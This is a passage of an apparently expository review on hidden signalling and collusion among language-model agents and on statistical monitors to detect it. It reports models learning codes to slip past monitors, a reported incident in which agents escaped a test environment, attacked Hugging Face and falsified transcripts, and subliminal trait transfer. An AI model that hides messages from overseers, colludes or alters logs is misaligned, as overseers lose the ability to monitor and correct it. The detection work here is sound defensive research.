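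Average accuracy on the digit task rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 has since had at least three successors, one of which, Opus 4.7, returned empty responses in a similar test. GPT-5.2 often refused in words, but its answers contained a partial code in six of 644 trials. A model that refuses may still be able to do the task.

Tailor and colleagues asked models for a code but left part of its design to them. Three models each wrote 400 texts under each of six rules, or 7,200 in total. One rule asked for the message in binary but did not specify which feature of the text should represent 0 or 1. In 706 texts, a program recovered the message from word lengths or initial letters, which the rule had not mentioned. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote 675 of these texts. Under the binary rule, some texts represented 0 and 1 with odd and even word lengths, and others used initial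 letters from the two halves of the alphabet.

To check for coincidence, Tailor and colleagues searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages and found none. They added some of the patterns to their program only after examining the texts, so they may have missed others.

The hidden messages in these texts aren't encrypted, so they contain a pattern that a monitor could count. In ASCII, the standard computer code for text, every lower-case letter begins with 011. With the word-length code, the first word in each group of eight therefore has an even number of letters, and the next two have an odd number. A six-letter message fixes whether 18 of the word lengths are odd or even. If innocent words are equally likely to be either, all 18 would match by chance in only about one in 260,000 texts. The monitor would have to work out that word length matters and find where the message starts. Trying many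 features and starting points raises the risk of a chance match, but pooling several texts would more than make up for it.

Agents with programming tools could avoid such regularities. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that agents could build schemes designed to be undetectable, although two agents rarely settled on exactly the same scheme without prior agreement.

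### Codes that emerged in training

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2025) studies codes that develop under pressure. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), Dineen, Ren and colleagues produced collusion either by updating the models' weights or by having separate learner models rewrite the agents' instructions after reading labelled examples. Some of the strategies survived paraphrasing when the process had optimised them to withstand it.

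Karpov reports that when OpenAI's o1 model colluded in that study, it tended towards "dog-whistling", readable text that conveys a message through its sentiment. The loan summaries with a favourable or unfavourable tone worked the same way. When a prompt asked for a properly hidden message, the payload reached about 4.6 bits. But training doesn't always lead to a code. In earlier work by Karpov and colleagues, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, failed to make a Llama model invent encrypted messages.

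In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised models for using certain words in their reasoning. In one task, a small Qwen model tracked a coin through a series of flips and lost points for writing "Heads" or "Tails". It learned to write R and L instead, or in other runs S and D or P and D, though no prompt had suggested a code. Each letter carries one bit, which the model passes to itself.

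To test whether the model relied on these letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, using the same letter in every problem. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to guessing. When they supplied the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%.

In another task, a model reasoned about characters in stories and lost points for using some of their names. It replaced the names with stand-ins such as nicknames, even for names that had never appeared in training. A list of known codewords would therefore miss many of the stand-ins. A monitor could still notice that the reasoning used characters' names far less often than before training.

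The only monitor in these experiments was a program that searched for the forbidden strings, so it missed any substitute. When Skaf and colleagues banned the asterisk in multiplication problems, the model wrote "times". When they banned that too, it used another multiplication sign. A person would have understood either substitute immediately, and comparing word counts before and after training would have shown one symbol replacing another. The coin code was hard to produce, and the model found one within six hours in only one of the three runs in the main experiment.

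### A code built from feedback alone

Dineen and colleagues tested models that they had neither retrained nor given a code. In their main experiment, the sender works for a security provider and the receiver for a customer. The sender knows which of four connections is malicious and is instructed to keep this confidential. In each round, it writes a 12-to-20-word summary of a public report that never changes. The receiver reads the summary and chooses a connection to block. Both agents then learn whether the choice was correct, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver chose.

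The secret is two bits per message. The monitor was another instance of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. It saw the report and one summary at a time, and was instructed to block apparent disclosures and coded messages. Each type of sender played ten games of 60 rounds, always with Sol as the receiver.

| Sender | Correct choices at the end | Messages that passed the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
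| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Random guessing would score 25%, and Sonnet scored lower because a blocked message counted as a failure. Opus built a working channel in three of its ten games. In one of them, it encoded the finding in the first letters of its adjectives. A receiver with no memory of earlier rounds still read 13 of 16 messages correctly, so reading the code took almost no shared history.

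Sol's messages were subtler. By the end of its first game, it had one sentence for each finding. One contained "the investigation team remains assigned" and another "the assigned team continues investigating". The receiver got all 16 final checks right with its memory of the game and only six without it. In 160 tests across the ten games, Dineen and colleagues replaced a message with one written for a different finding, and the receiver followed the replacement every time.

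The agents had a strong incentive to find a code, because the team scored only when the receiver blocked the right connection. The result may also depend on details of the set-up. Dineen and colleagues developed this task from an earlier one with a confidential secret, and only two of 20 games of that earlier task met their criterion for a working channel.

Paraphrasing disrupted established codes but did not stop new ones from forming. When another instance rewrote the final messages, Sol's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. But three pairs whose messages were paraphrased from the first round still reached accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. Some rewrites changed the facts, for example by describing available logs as under review, so the content may have carried part of the signal.

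### What a log of those games would reveal

The monitor in these games never compared messages with one another or with the receiver's choices. In the first Sol game, the four sentences appear five, three, five and three times in the 16 final checks, and the receiver always makes the same choice after a given sentence. Randomly shuffling the choices would produce such a perfect match only about once in ten million tries. This test needs no examples of innocent text. The public report is identical in every round, so it cannot be an innocent explanation for the match.

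Dineen and colleagues ran a similar test in a simpler game, in which Sonnet sent messages to Sol by picking one of four ready-made summaries. From Sol's history, they built a table that listed the guess that had most often succeeded for each sentence. The table gave the correct guess for 61.3% of the final messages, compared with 64.7% for Sol. An operator that logs messages, actions and outcomes could build the same table.

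A log may contain a readable signal before the receiver can use it. Dineen and colleagues worked out what each sentence meant at the end of a game, then used those meanings to decode messages from round four. This gave 9.7 percentage points more correct answers than the receiver gave in that round.

These codes are easy to count partly because of how the receiver learns. Dineen and colleagues calculate how quickly a simple learner would improve by remembering which guesses had worked for each message. With four possible messages, its expected accuracy is 71% after eight rounds and nearly 99% after 24. With a trillion equally likely messages, it almost never sees the same one twice, and its expected accuracy is still 25% after 24 rounds. A language model can also learn from messages that are similar but not identical, but they must share some feature that recurs and keeps its meaning, and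 a monitor can count that feature too.

In one of their controls, they erased the sender's memory in the simpler game. The sender then often chose the summary whose number on the menu matched the secret. The order of the menu changed every round and the receiver never saw it, so the same summary stood for different secrets in different rounds, and accuracy fell from 95% to 39%.

A code can also keep its meaning when the subject changes. In an earlier study that allowed signalling, the public report varied between rounds. Dineen and colleagues replaced 56 messages with messages sent for a different secret, and 47 of the replacements also summarised a different report. The receiver followed the replacement in all 56 cases.

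However, each pair tends to develop its own code. When the receiver in the Sonnet-to-Sol game had another pair's history instead of its own, it was right only 33% of the time. This is another reason to pool each pair's transcripts separately.

This reasoning doesn't apply to conventions that instances already share, since these don't need to be simple enough to learn from feedback. Dineen and colleagues asked separate instances of Sol to match numbers with weather descriptions. Without practice, senders and receivers both ordered the descriptions from clear skies to thunderstorms. With 64 descriptions of time, weather and elevation, they agreed in about 91% of cases, compared with 1.6% by chance. The instructions openly asked them to coordinate, so this was not secret signalling, but the result supports Motwani and colleagues' suggestion that instances of one model could find the same convention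 independently.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) to find out when the transfer occurs.

Researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any reply that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the teacher's prompt. The student may then favour the teacher's animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

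The filter fails because no individual number has anything to do with wolves. The trait seems to lie in small differences in how often the teacher writes certain digits. Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, identified digits on which the teacher's and student's predictions differed, and leaving those digits out of the training removed the effect. Comparing thousands of the teacher's lists with those of an ordinary copy might therefore show that something had changed, but not that the change concerned wolves.

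The effect is fragile in the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. It occurred with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model, and was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. Removing the system prompt from the test lowered the share of wolf answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public.

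Subliminal learning differs from signalling between running instances because nobody encodes a particular message, and the student picks up the trait by training on the numbers, not by reading them. Two sellers with fixed weights therefore could not use it to agree on a price. It matters more to a company that trains new models on its agents' output, because checking the meaning of every example may not stop an unwanted trait from spreading.

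### A message board that anyone could read

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

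OpenAI traces the practice back to May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. In July, agents began putting messages in the names of folders in the store.

The agents also developed a working vocabulary. METR lists terms such as HOLD, VETO and STOP for managing joint projects, and reports that agents called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen an answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. Outsiders might need to read several messages to understand these terms, but the agents were not using innocent-looking words to hide a second meaning. METR prints a sample message, a long string of capitals in which an agent names itself and the recipient and asks for details of some research.

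This was unplanned communication, but it wasn't steganography, because the messages did not look like ordinary folder names. They were only partly hidden, by their unusual location, and finding them did not require statistics on word choice. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. OpenAI's responders linked it to an evaluation in which agents were using the package store as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

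Pooled monitoring depends on accurate logs, but some agents in this incident found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found successful alterations, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor that counts words or actions would need a record of tool calls that agents cannot change.

Other reports of agents working together are not necessarily evidence of hidden signalling, because agents can team up without a hidden code. For example, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) describes eight simulations by the company Emergence AI and reports that agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions.

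Strange vocabulary does not prove that a code exists. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports that, in evaluations of OpenAI's o3, the model's reasoning used unusual terms in non-standard ways and was sometimes hard to interpret. A pooled count would pick up these terms as well as codewords. To tell the two apart, a monitor has to check whether the words carry information that the sender was supposed to withhold, for example by testing whether they predict the secret or the receiver's next action.

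### Fixed and shifting codes in the record

The main experiments differ in how much of the code came from the researchers.

| Hidden signal | Origin of the code | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in first letters | Researchers specified it | Meanings can change with each answer, but the ten letters don't |
| Word lengths and initials | Researchers asked for a code and the model chose the pattern | One pattern within a text, several across texts |
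| R and L for sides of a coin | Emerged when training penalised the usual words | Fixed in each successful run, different between runs |
| Wording of security updates | Emerged from feedback, despite an instruction to keep the secret | One wording per finding in the game shown in full, different codes between pairs |

The codes that agents developed without being asked were mostly fixed for the agents that used them, and simple enough to count. The stand-ins for unseen names are a partial exception, because the model applied a general method instead of a short list of codewords. None of these codes used encryption or changed its meaning on a secret schedule. The readers that missed a code in these experiments generally judged each text separately or searched for a fixed list of words. A count over many texts would have had more evidence to use.

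The record may be biased towards fixed codes, though. Researchers can describe only the codes they detect or decode, and a well-encrypted code would probably go unnoticed. The experiments also gave shifting codes little opportunity to develop, because the public report in the security game never changed and the coin task needed only two symbols. Agents that work on varied tasks for months would have more contexts to use, and agents with programming tools could use encryption.

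Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, and much of it from models instructed to hide something. Karpov cites a 2025 post by Lopez, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, as documenting real attempts at steganographic communication by AI systems. But in the Hugging Face incident, the largest case here outside a designed experiment, agents that could write openly did so. The security game is the strongest evidence that agents could stop writing openly when monitored, because Sol and Terra built a channel in every game even though a monitor read each message before delivery.

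## Innocent baselines and false alarms in real logs

A pooled count needs a baseline, the distribution of text that innocent instances would produce on the same tasks. If Seller A writes "steady" 52% of the time, that suggests a code only if innocent sellers write it at a different rate, such as 50%.

### Why an innocent baseline may be circular

Anwar and colleagues call a baseline of innocent examples circular for the written reasoning of language models, because collecting the examples requires a way to recognise them. They see a similar difficulty with messages between models. A baseline from one model may not fit another, since normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods. Looking for odd text instead can miss hidden messages that look ordinary and flag harmless side effects of training. The strange vocabulary of o3 may be one such side effect.

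The argument is convincing against a monitor that needs a collection of text certified as innocent. But some tests only need text that cannot contain the message in question, and an operator can produce that, because an instance that doesn't know a secret can't encode it, whatever conventions it has learned. In the security game, for example, an operator could rerun the sender's prompt with each of the four possible findings, changing nothing else. If the wording of the summaries varies with the finding by more than chance would explain, the finding has leaked.

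This comparison requires guessing the secret, and it works only where honest text has no reason to depend on that secret. For example, a seller with an empty warehouse will write about shortages, so a rerun with a full warehouse will change the message even if there is no code.

### Control runs and shuffled logs

In a matched control run, the operator gives fresh instances the same tasks but removes what colluders would need, such as a partner or a bonus on combined profit. If the model learned a convention in training, the control instances can use it too, but have no incentive to. The main risk is that staged tasks differ from real ones in ways that change word counts. Wu describes the same problem with photographs, where a detector trained on images from one source can falsely flag someone whose pictures come from another.

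A monitor can also take its baseline from the suspects' own log. It counts how often A's "steady" coincides with B holding its price, then randomly reassigns B's actions to other hours and counts again. Shuffling preserves each agent's habits, even strange ones, and removes only the link between the two agents. A monitor could use this method to detect Sol's sentences in the security game's log without any innocent text.

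Two agents' behaviour can be correlated because both react to the same conditions. Suppose demand is high in half of all hours. In those hours, A writes "steady" 70% of the time and B holds its price 70% of the time, each reacting only to demand. In the other hours, both figures are 30%. A's word and B's action then match (both occur or neither does) in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of hours, compared with 50% in the shuffled log. Over 400 hours, this gives z = 3.2, even though B ignored every message. Shuffling only among hours with the same demand raises the baseline to 58% and removes the false alarm, but the monitor has to know that demand matters.

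Jo (2026) similarly concludes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much agreement between AI models counts as excessive depends on the chosen baseline and on which models and questions are included. A common baseline treats the models' answers as independent. Under this baseline, two models that are each right 75% of the time should be both right or both wrong on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of questions. But suppose both always get the easy half of the questions right, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each hard question right. They would then agree on 75% of questions.

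Instances of the same model also behave more alike than unrelated agents do, even before they interact. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated the similarity that players show by default from the similarity they adopt when incentives reward it. In their coordination games, language models chose similarly by default and also adjusted to the incentives, but they were worse than people at choosing differently when that was rewarded. Two sellers based on the same model may therefore raise their prices together because the same weights respond to the same market. The right comparison for such a pair is two other instances of that model that cannot communicate.

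Comparing each instance with the rest, as the clustering methods do with photographers, is useful only if the instances do similar jobs. An instance that sells fresh fish will write differently from 20 that sell steel, so it will be the outlier every time.

### How easily a test can tell two models apart

An operator could also give the logged prompts to a trusted model and compare its text with the agents' text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measures how sensitive such a comparison is, to help customers of online model services check whether a provider runs the model it advertises.

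The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a reference model and from the service. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token, then averages these counts over pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the service's sample, and pairs with one answer from each. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. If answers from the same source match at 10 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 8, the statistic is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. The statistic is about zero if both sources have the same distribution. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources and recalculates it after each shuffle.

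Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer. They allowed a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Difference between the two sources | Share of tests that detected it |
|---|---|
| Reduced numerical precision or a watermark | 77.4% (median) |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | More than 50% |
| Two closely related Llama models | 75% and 76% in two examples |
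| Models not both from the Llama family | 100% |

The test could detect all of these differences, although only the watermarked text contained a hidden signal. If the trusted model comes from another developer, a few hundred short answers will distinguish it from the agents, whether or not the agents collude. The trusted model therefore has to be the same model as the agents, with the same settings, but then it may have learned the same signalling convention in training.

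Using the same model can also be difficult, because services that offer it may run different versions. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered four Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights published by Meta, even though a service passed if it matched either the full-precision or the half-precision version. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

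A company that rents its agents' model could see word frequencies change overnight because the provider has changed its software. An update meant for one kind of text can also affect others. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed detectably too. If a provider adds a watermark, every agent's messages will contain a keyed signal unrelated to collusion. An operator can watch for such changes by sending the same prompts every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

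### Applying these tests to logs

Gao and colleagues' test only compares answers to the same prompt, but a log usually contains just one answer per prompt. *DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test by Zhu and colleagues that fits logs better. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a reference model, then ranks the service's answer among them using the reference model's token probabilities. If the service and the reference model have the same distribution of answers, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks over thousands of prompts reveals a difference. An operator with access to the reference model's token probabilities could use each logged message as the single answer and generate the reference answers with a clean instance.

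*DiFR* also discusses a stricter check for when both sides know the seed, the number that determines the sampler's random choices. Given the same prompt and seed, a model should produce almost exactly the same text again. The check could therefore expose even a perfect code that replaces the sampler's random numbers with encrypted bits. Such a code preserves the text's distribution, but the text would no longer match the seed. The check would not expose an agent that follows a code in its prompt, because the rerun would follow the code too.

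### A detector that combines five signals

Ghanem combines several kinds of baseline in one detector for an outside monitor. In the procurement auction, supplier agents bid in round after round, and some of them may have agreed on who will win. The detector works as follows:

1. It estimates the mutual information between what an agent writes and an outcome, such as who wins the round. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. A neural network estimates it across many runs.
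2. It measures how strongly outcomes are linked to particular agents, then shuffles the agents' identities many times. The result is the number of standard deviations between the real value and the shuffled average.
3. It compares the frequencies of tokens and short token sequences with a model of innocent text for the same context.
4. It looks for unusual regularity in the intervals between messages and in the rate of actions.
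5. It measures how much the order of tool calls and their contents vary.
6. A classifier combines these measurements into one score, and the monitor flags a run if the score exceeds a threshold set on control runs.

The first measurement could detect a meaning channel, which word counts would miss. In Ghanem's example, a reviewer signals one bit by opening with either a strength or a weakness of the work. Both openings are honest and common, but over many reviews the choice between them would predict what the partner does.

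Mutual information is easy to overestimate from limited data. If A's two words and B's two actions are equally common and match 60% of the time, the true value is about 0.03 bits. But if a monitor sorts unrelated messages and outcomes into ten categories each, simple counting over 1,000 rounds will give an estimate of about 0.06 bits by chance alone. Neural estimators also have errors, so Ghanem compares each estimate with estimates from control runs instead of with zero.

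The identity test is valid only if innocent agents are interchangeable. An innocent supplier with the cheapest factory will win more often than the others, and shuffling identities will make that look suspicious. The token comparison needs a model of innocent text, so Anwar and colleagues' objection applies to it.

### Setting the threshold on control runs

Ghanem sets the threshold at the score that only 1% or 0.1% of control runs exceed. The method doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator needs at least 999 control runs, and with exactly 999 the highest score becomes the threshold. Even then, that rate holds only on average, and about one operator in 20 would get a threshold that flags more than 0.3% of innocent runs.

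The control runs must also resemble the live ones. After a model update or a change of task, the old threshold no longer guarantees the intended false-alarm rate.

Ghanem plans to test the detector against colluders that keep rewriting their code to lower the score it gives them while still sending a minimum payload. The colluders would know how the detector works but not which control runs set the threshold. Because the published results are placeholders, the detector's real error rates are unknown.

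*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) found that mutual information between players' actions was a good indicator of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors and in poker. In Rock Paper Scissors, it detected varying levels of collusion. Honest players of that game have few reasons to make related moves, whereas sellers in the same market constantly react to the same news, so the result supports using mutual information more than it supports using zero as the baseline in a market.

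### A false alarm on a public wiki

In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as a message board. They were working on timed research questions and passed answers to one another. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, which was separate from the one at Hugging Face. Because the agents wrote openly, researchers can use their posts to check coordination statistics against what the agents did, which is rarely possible.

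Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than expected by chance. The test counts pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours by two different agents. It then shuffles the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times, repeating the count each time.

A mistake in the first attempt produced a p-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination because chance would produce such a result only about once in 2,000 tries. The program had removed every pair by a single agent before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents. No shuffled log could exceed that count, whatever the agents had done. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of different-agent pairs was identical to the total number of pairs.

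In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6%) came from different agents, significantly fewer than in the shuffled logs. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page, which is ordinary behaviour. A monitor that used only the p-value would not have detected that the result had changed direction.

The agents had nevertheless coordinated. Murtuza found language typical of messages between agents, such as "relay" and "cohort", in 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 edits. A correct test can therefore miss readable coordination if it uses the wrong statistic.

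A few busy pages can also dominate a count of pairs. When Murtuza included eight general pages, such as the wiki's front page, the number of pairs rose from 27,162 to 556,513, and the share of pairs made by different agents rose to 95.2%. Nearly every visitor edits a front page, so most of those pairs provide little evidence about coordination. In a company's logs, a shared task list or a common template could have the same effect.

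### When simultaneous starts look like influence

Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, studied the same wiki with a model in which each new arrival can trigger others. The fitted model attributed 0.6 to 0.9 further arrivals to each one. This may reflect the test environment, which seems to have started agents in waves, rather than agents recruiting their successors. The model cannot distinguish twenty agents that the environment starts within ten minutes from twenty that follow one another.

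Lütje also examined how conventions spread. Some newcomers began using a coordination marker after writing a first page without one. Of these, 40.2% had previously requested other pages that contained a marker, compared with 31.7% of those that never adopted one. Lütje first interpreted this as agents learning from what they read, then withdrew that claim. Agents running the same model with similar instructions might visit the same pages and independently arrive at the same marker.

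Similar instructions could explain other shared habits. Lütje suggests that one naming pattern succeeded because every agent had the same four building blocks in its prompt, although the data cannot rule out other explanations. Unlike outside researchers, an operator can check the prompts and record what each agent received.

### Half a million pairs

Even with a perfect baseline, testing many pairs of agents produces false alarms, just as testing many pairs of words does. A company with 1,000 instances has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor will flag about 500 innocent pairs. If ten pairs collude and the monitor catches 80% of them, it will flag eight more. Only about 1.6% of the flagged pairs are colluding, so an investigator would have to examine more than 60 on average to find one.

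The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. With 499,500 pairs, keeping the risk of any false alarm at 1% requires a false-positive rate of 0.01/499,500 for each pair, or about one in 50 million. Gao and colleagues used this correction when they tested some services with three sets of prompts, allowing each test a third of the total risk.

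The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. For a limit of 10%, the monitor sorts the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.1/m times its rank. It flags that pair and every pair before it. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and compares how much text is needed to catch eight of the ten signalling pairs.

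| Rule | Threshold (z) | Innocent pairs flagged | Text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per pair, no correction | 3.1 | about 500 | 1× |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | about 4.6 | about 1 | about 2× |
| Bonferroni, 1% overall | 5.5 | 0.01 | about 2.6× |

Without the extra text, the Bonferroni threshold would catch fewer than one of the ten guilty pairs on average.

Even with enough text, it is hard to know whether a score has a one-in-50-million chance of occurring innocently. A shuffling test would need about 50 million shuffles, and a threshold based on control runs would need about 50 million runs. A formula avoids this work but assumes that scores follow a bell curve far into its tail, and real detector scores often don't. The pairs are also not independent, so one instance with an odd but innocent habit could trigger alarms in many of its 999 pairs. The Bonferroni correction allows for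 any dependence between pairs, while the standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers only some kinds.

An operator can avoid extreme thresholds by testing fewer pairs. If each instance exchanges messages with only five others, there are 2,500 pairs to test, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces two or three false alarms. Testing only these pairs leaves out colluders that communicate through a shared file or a third agent.

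The monitor can also test the flagged pairs again on new logs. If it flags about 508 pairs in January and tests only those on February's logs, again at 0.1%, it should keep about six guilty pairs and at most one innocent one. But the second test removes only false alarms caused by chance, so it will still flag two innocent sellers every month if both react to demand.

Those cases need a different kind of test. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening first with statistics that take little compute, then measuring the steganographic gap in the cases that look suspicious. Denamganaï's replay test could serve the same purpose, because rewording a message leaves demand unchanged. Before relying on it, an operator should replay some logged prompts unedited and check that they reproduce the logged actions, as Denamganaï did.

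### Linking evidence across sessions

Many agents work in short sessions, and a monitor that resets its evidence total each session may never gather enough. Suppose every session contains 20 choices between "steady" and "stable", and each "steady" adds 0.057 bits of evidence against A. Even 20 in a row add only 1.1 bits, so no single session can reach a threshold of 6.6 bits, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1%.

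Ghanem proposes two remedies. The monitor can store a summary of each agent's behaviour and estimate mutual information over all of its sessions together, or it can run a sequential test that carries evidence from one session to the next.

One sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all choices so far. For an innocent agent, the expected value of this product stays at 1 however long the test runs. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. A monitor that flags an agent when the product reaches 1/α can check it after every session without raising the false-positive rate above α.

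To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% across all 499,500 pairs, the product must reach about 50 million, or 25.6 bits. The test then needs about 22,000 of A's choices, or 1,100 sessions, compared with 5,700 choices for a single suspect. Setting this limit requires the correct innocent frequencies but no control runs.

The monitor also needs a reliable record of which sessions belong to the same agent. On the wiki, agents chose their own names, and Lütje found generic names in use for up to 588 hours and one group of agents using three names within three minutes. If half of the choices recorded under A's name come from innocent agents, the share of "steady" falls from 52% to 51%, and the monitor needs about four times as many choices to detect the signal. Operators should therefore assign identifiers themselves and store them where agents cannot change them.

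Linking can also fail for mundane reasons. Murtuza's program initially matched none of 5,217 page deletions to the edits on those pages, because one file included the wiki's name in its page titles and the other did not. After the correction, it matched 3,969.

When instances exist for only one task, the operator can link them by role, for example by pooling the transcripts of every instance that has negotiated for the same supplier. This works if successive instances use the same code, either because it is in their standing instructions or because they learned it in training.

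A long-running total is especially vulnerable to model updates. If an update raises the innocent frequency of "steady" from 50% to 52%, every seller's total will grow as fast as A's did and eventually cross the limit. The operator can restart the test after each known update, or compare each seller with the others on the same day to cancel out changes that affect them all. However, that comparison would also miss a code that all the sellers had adopted.
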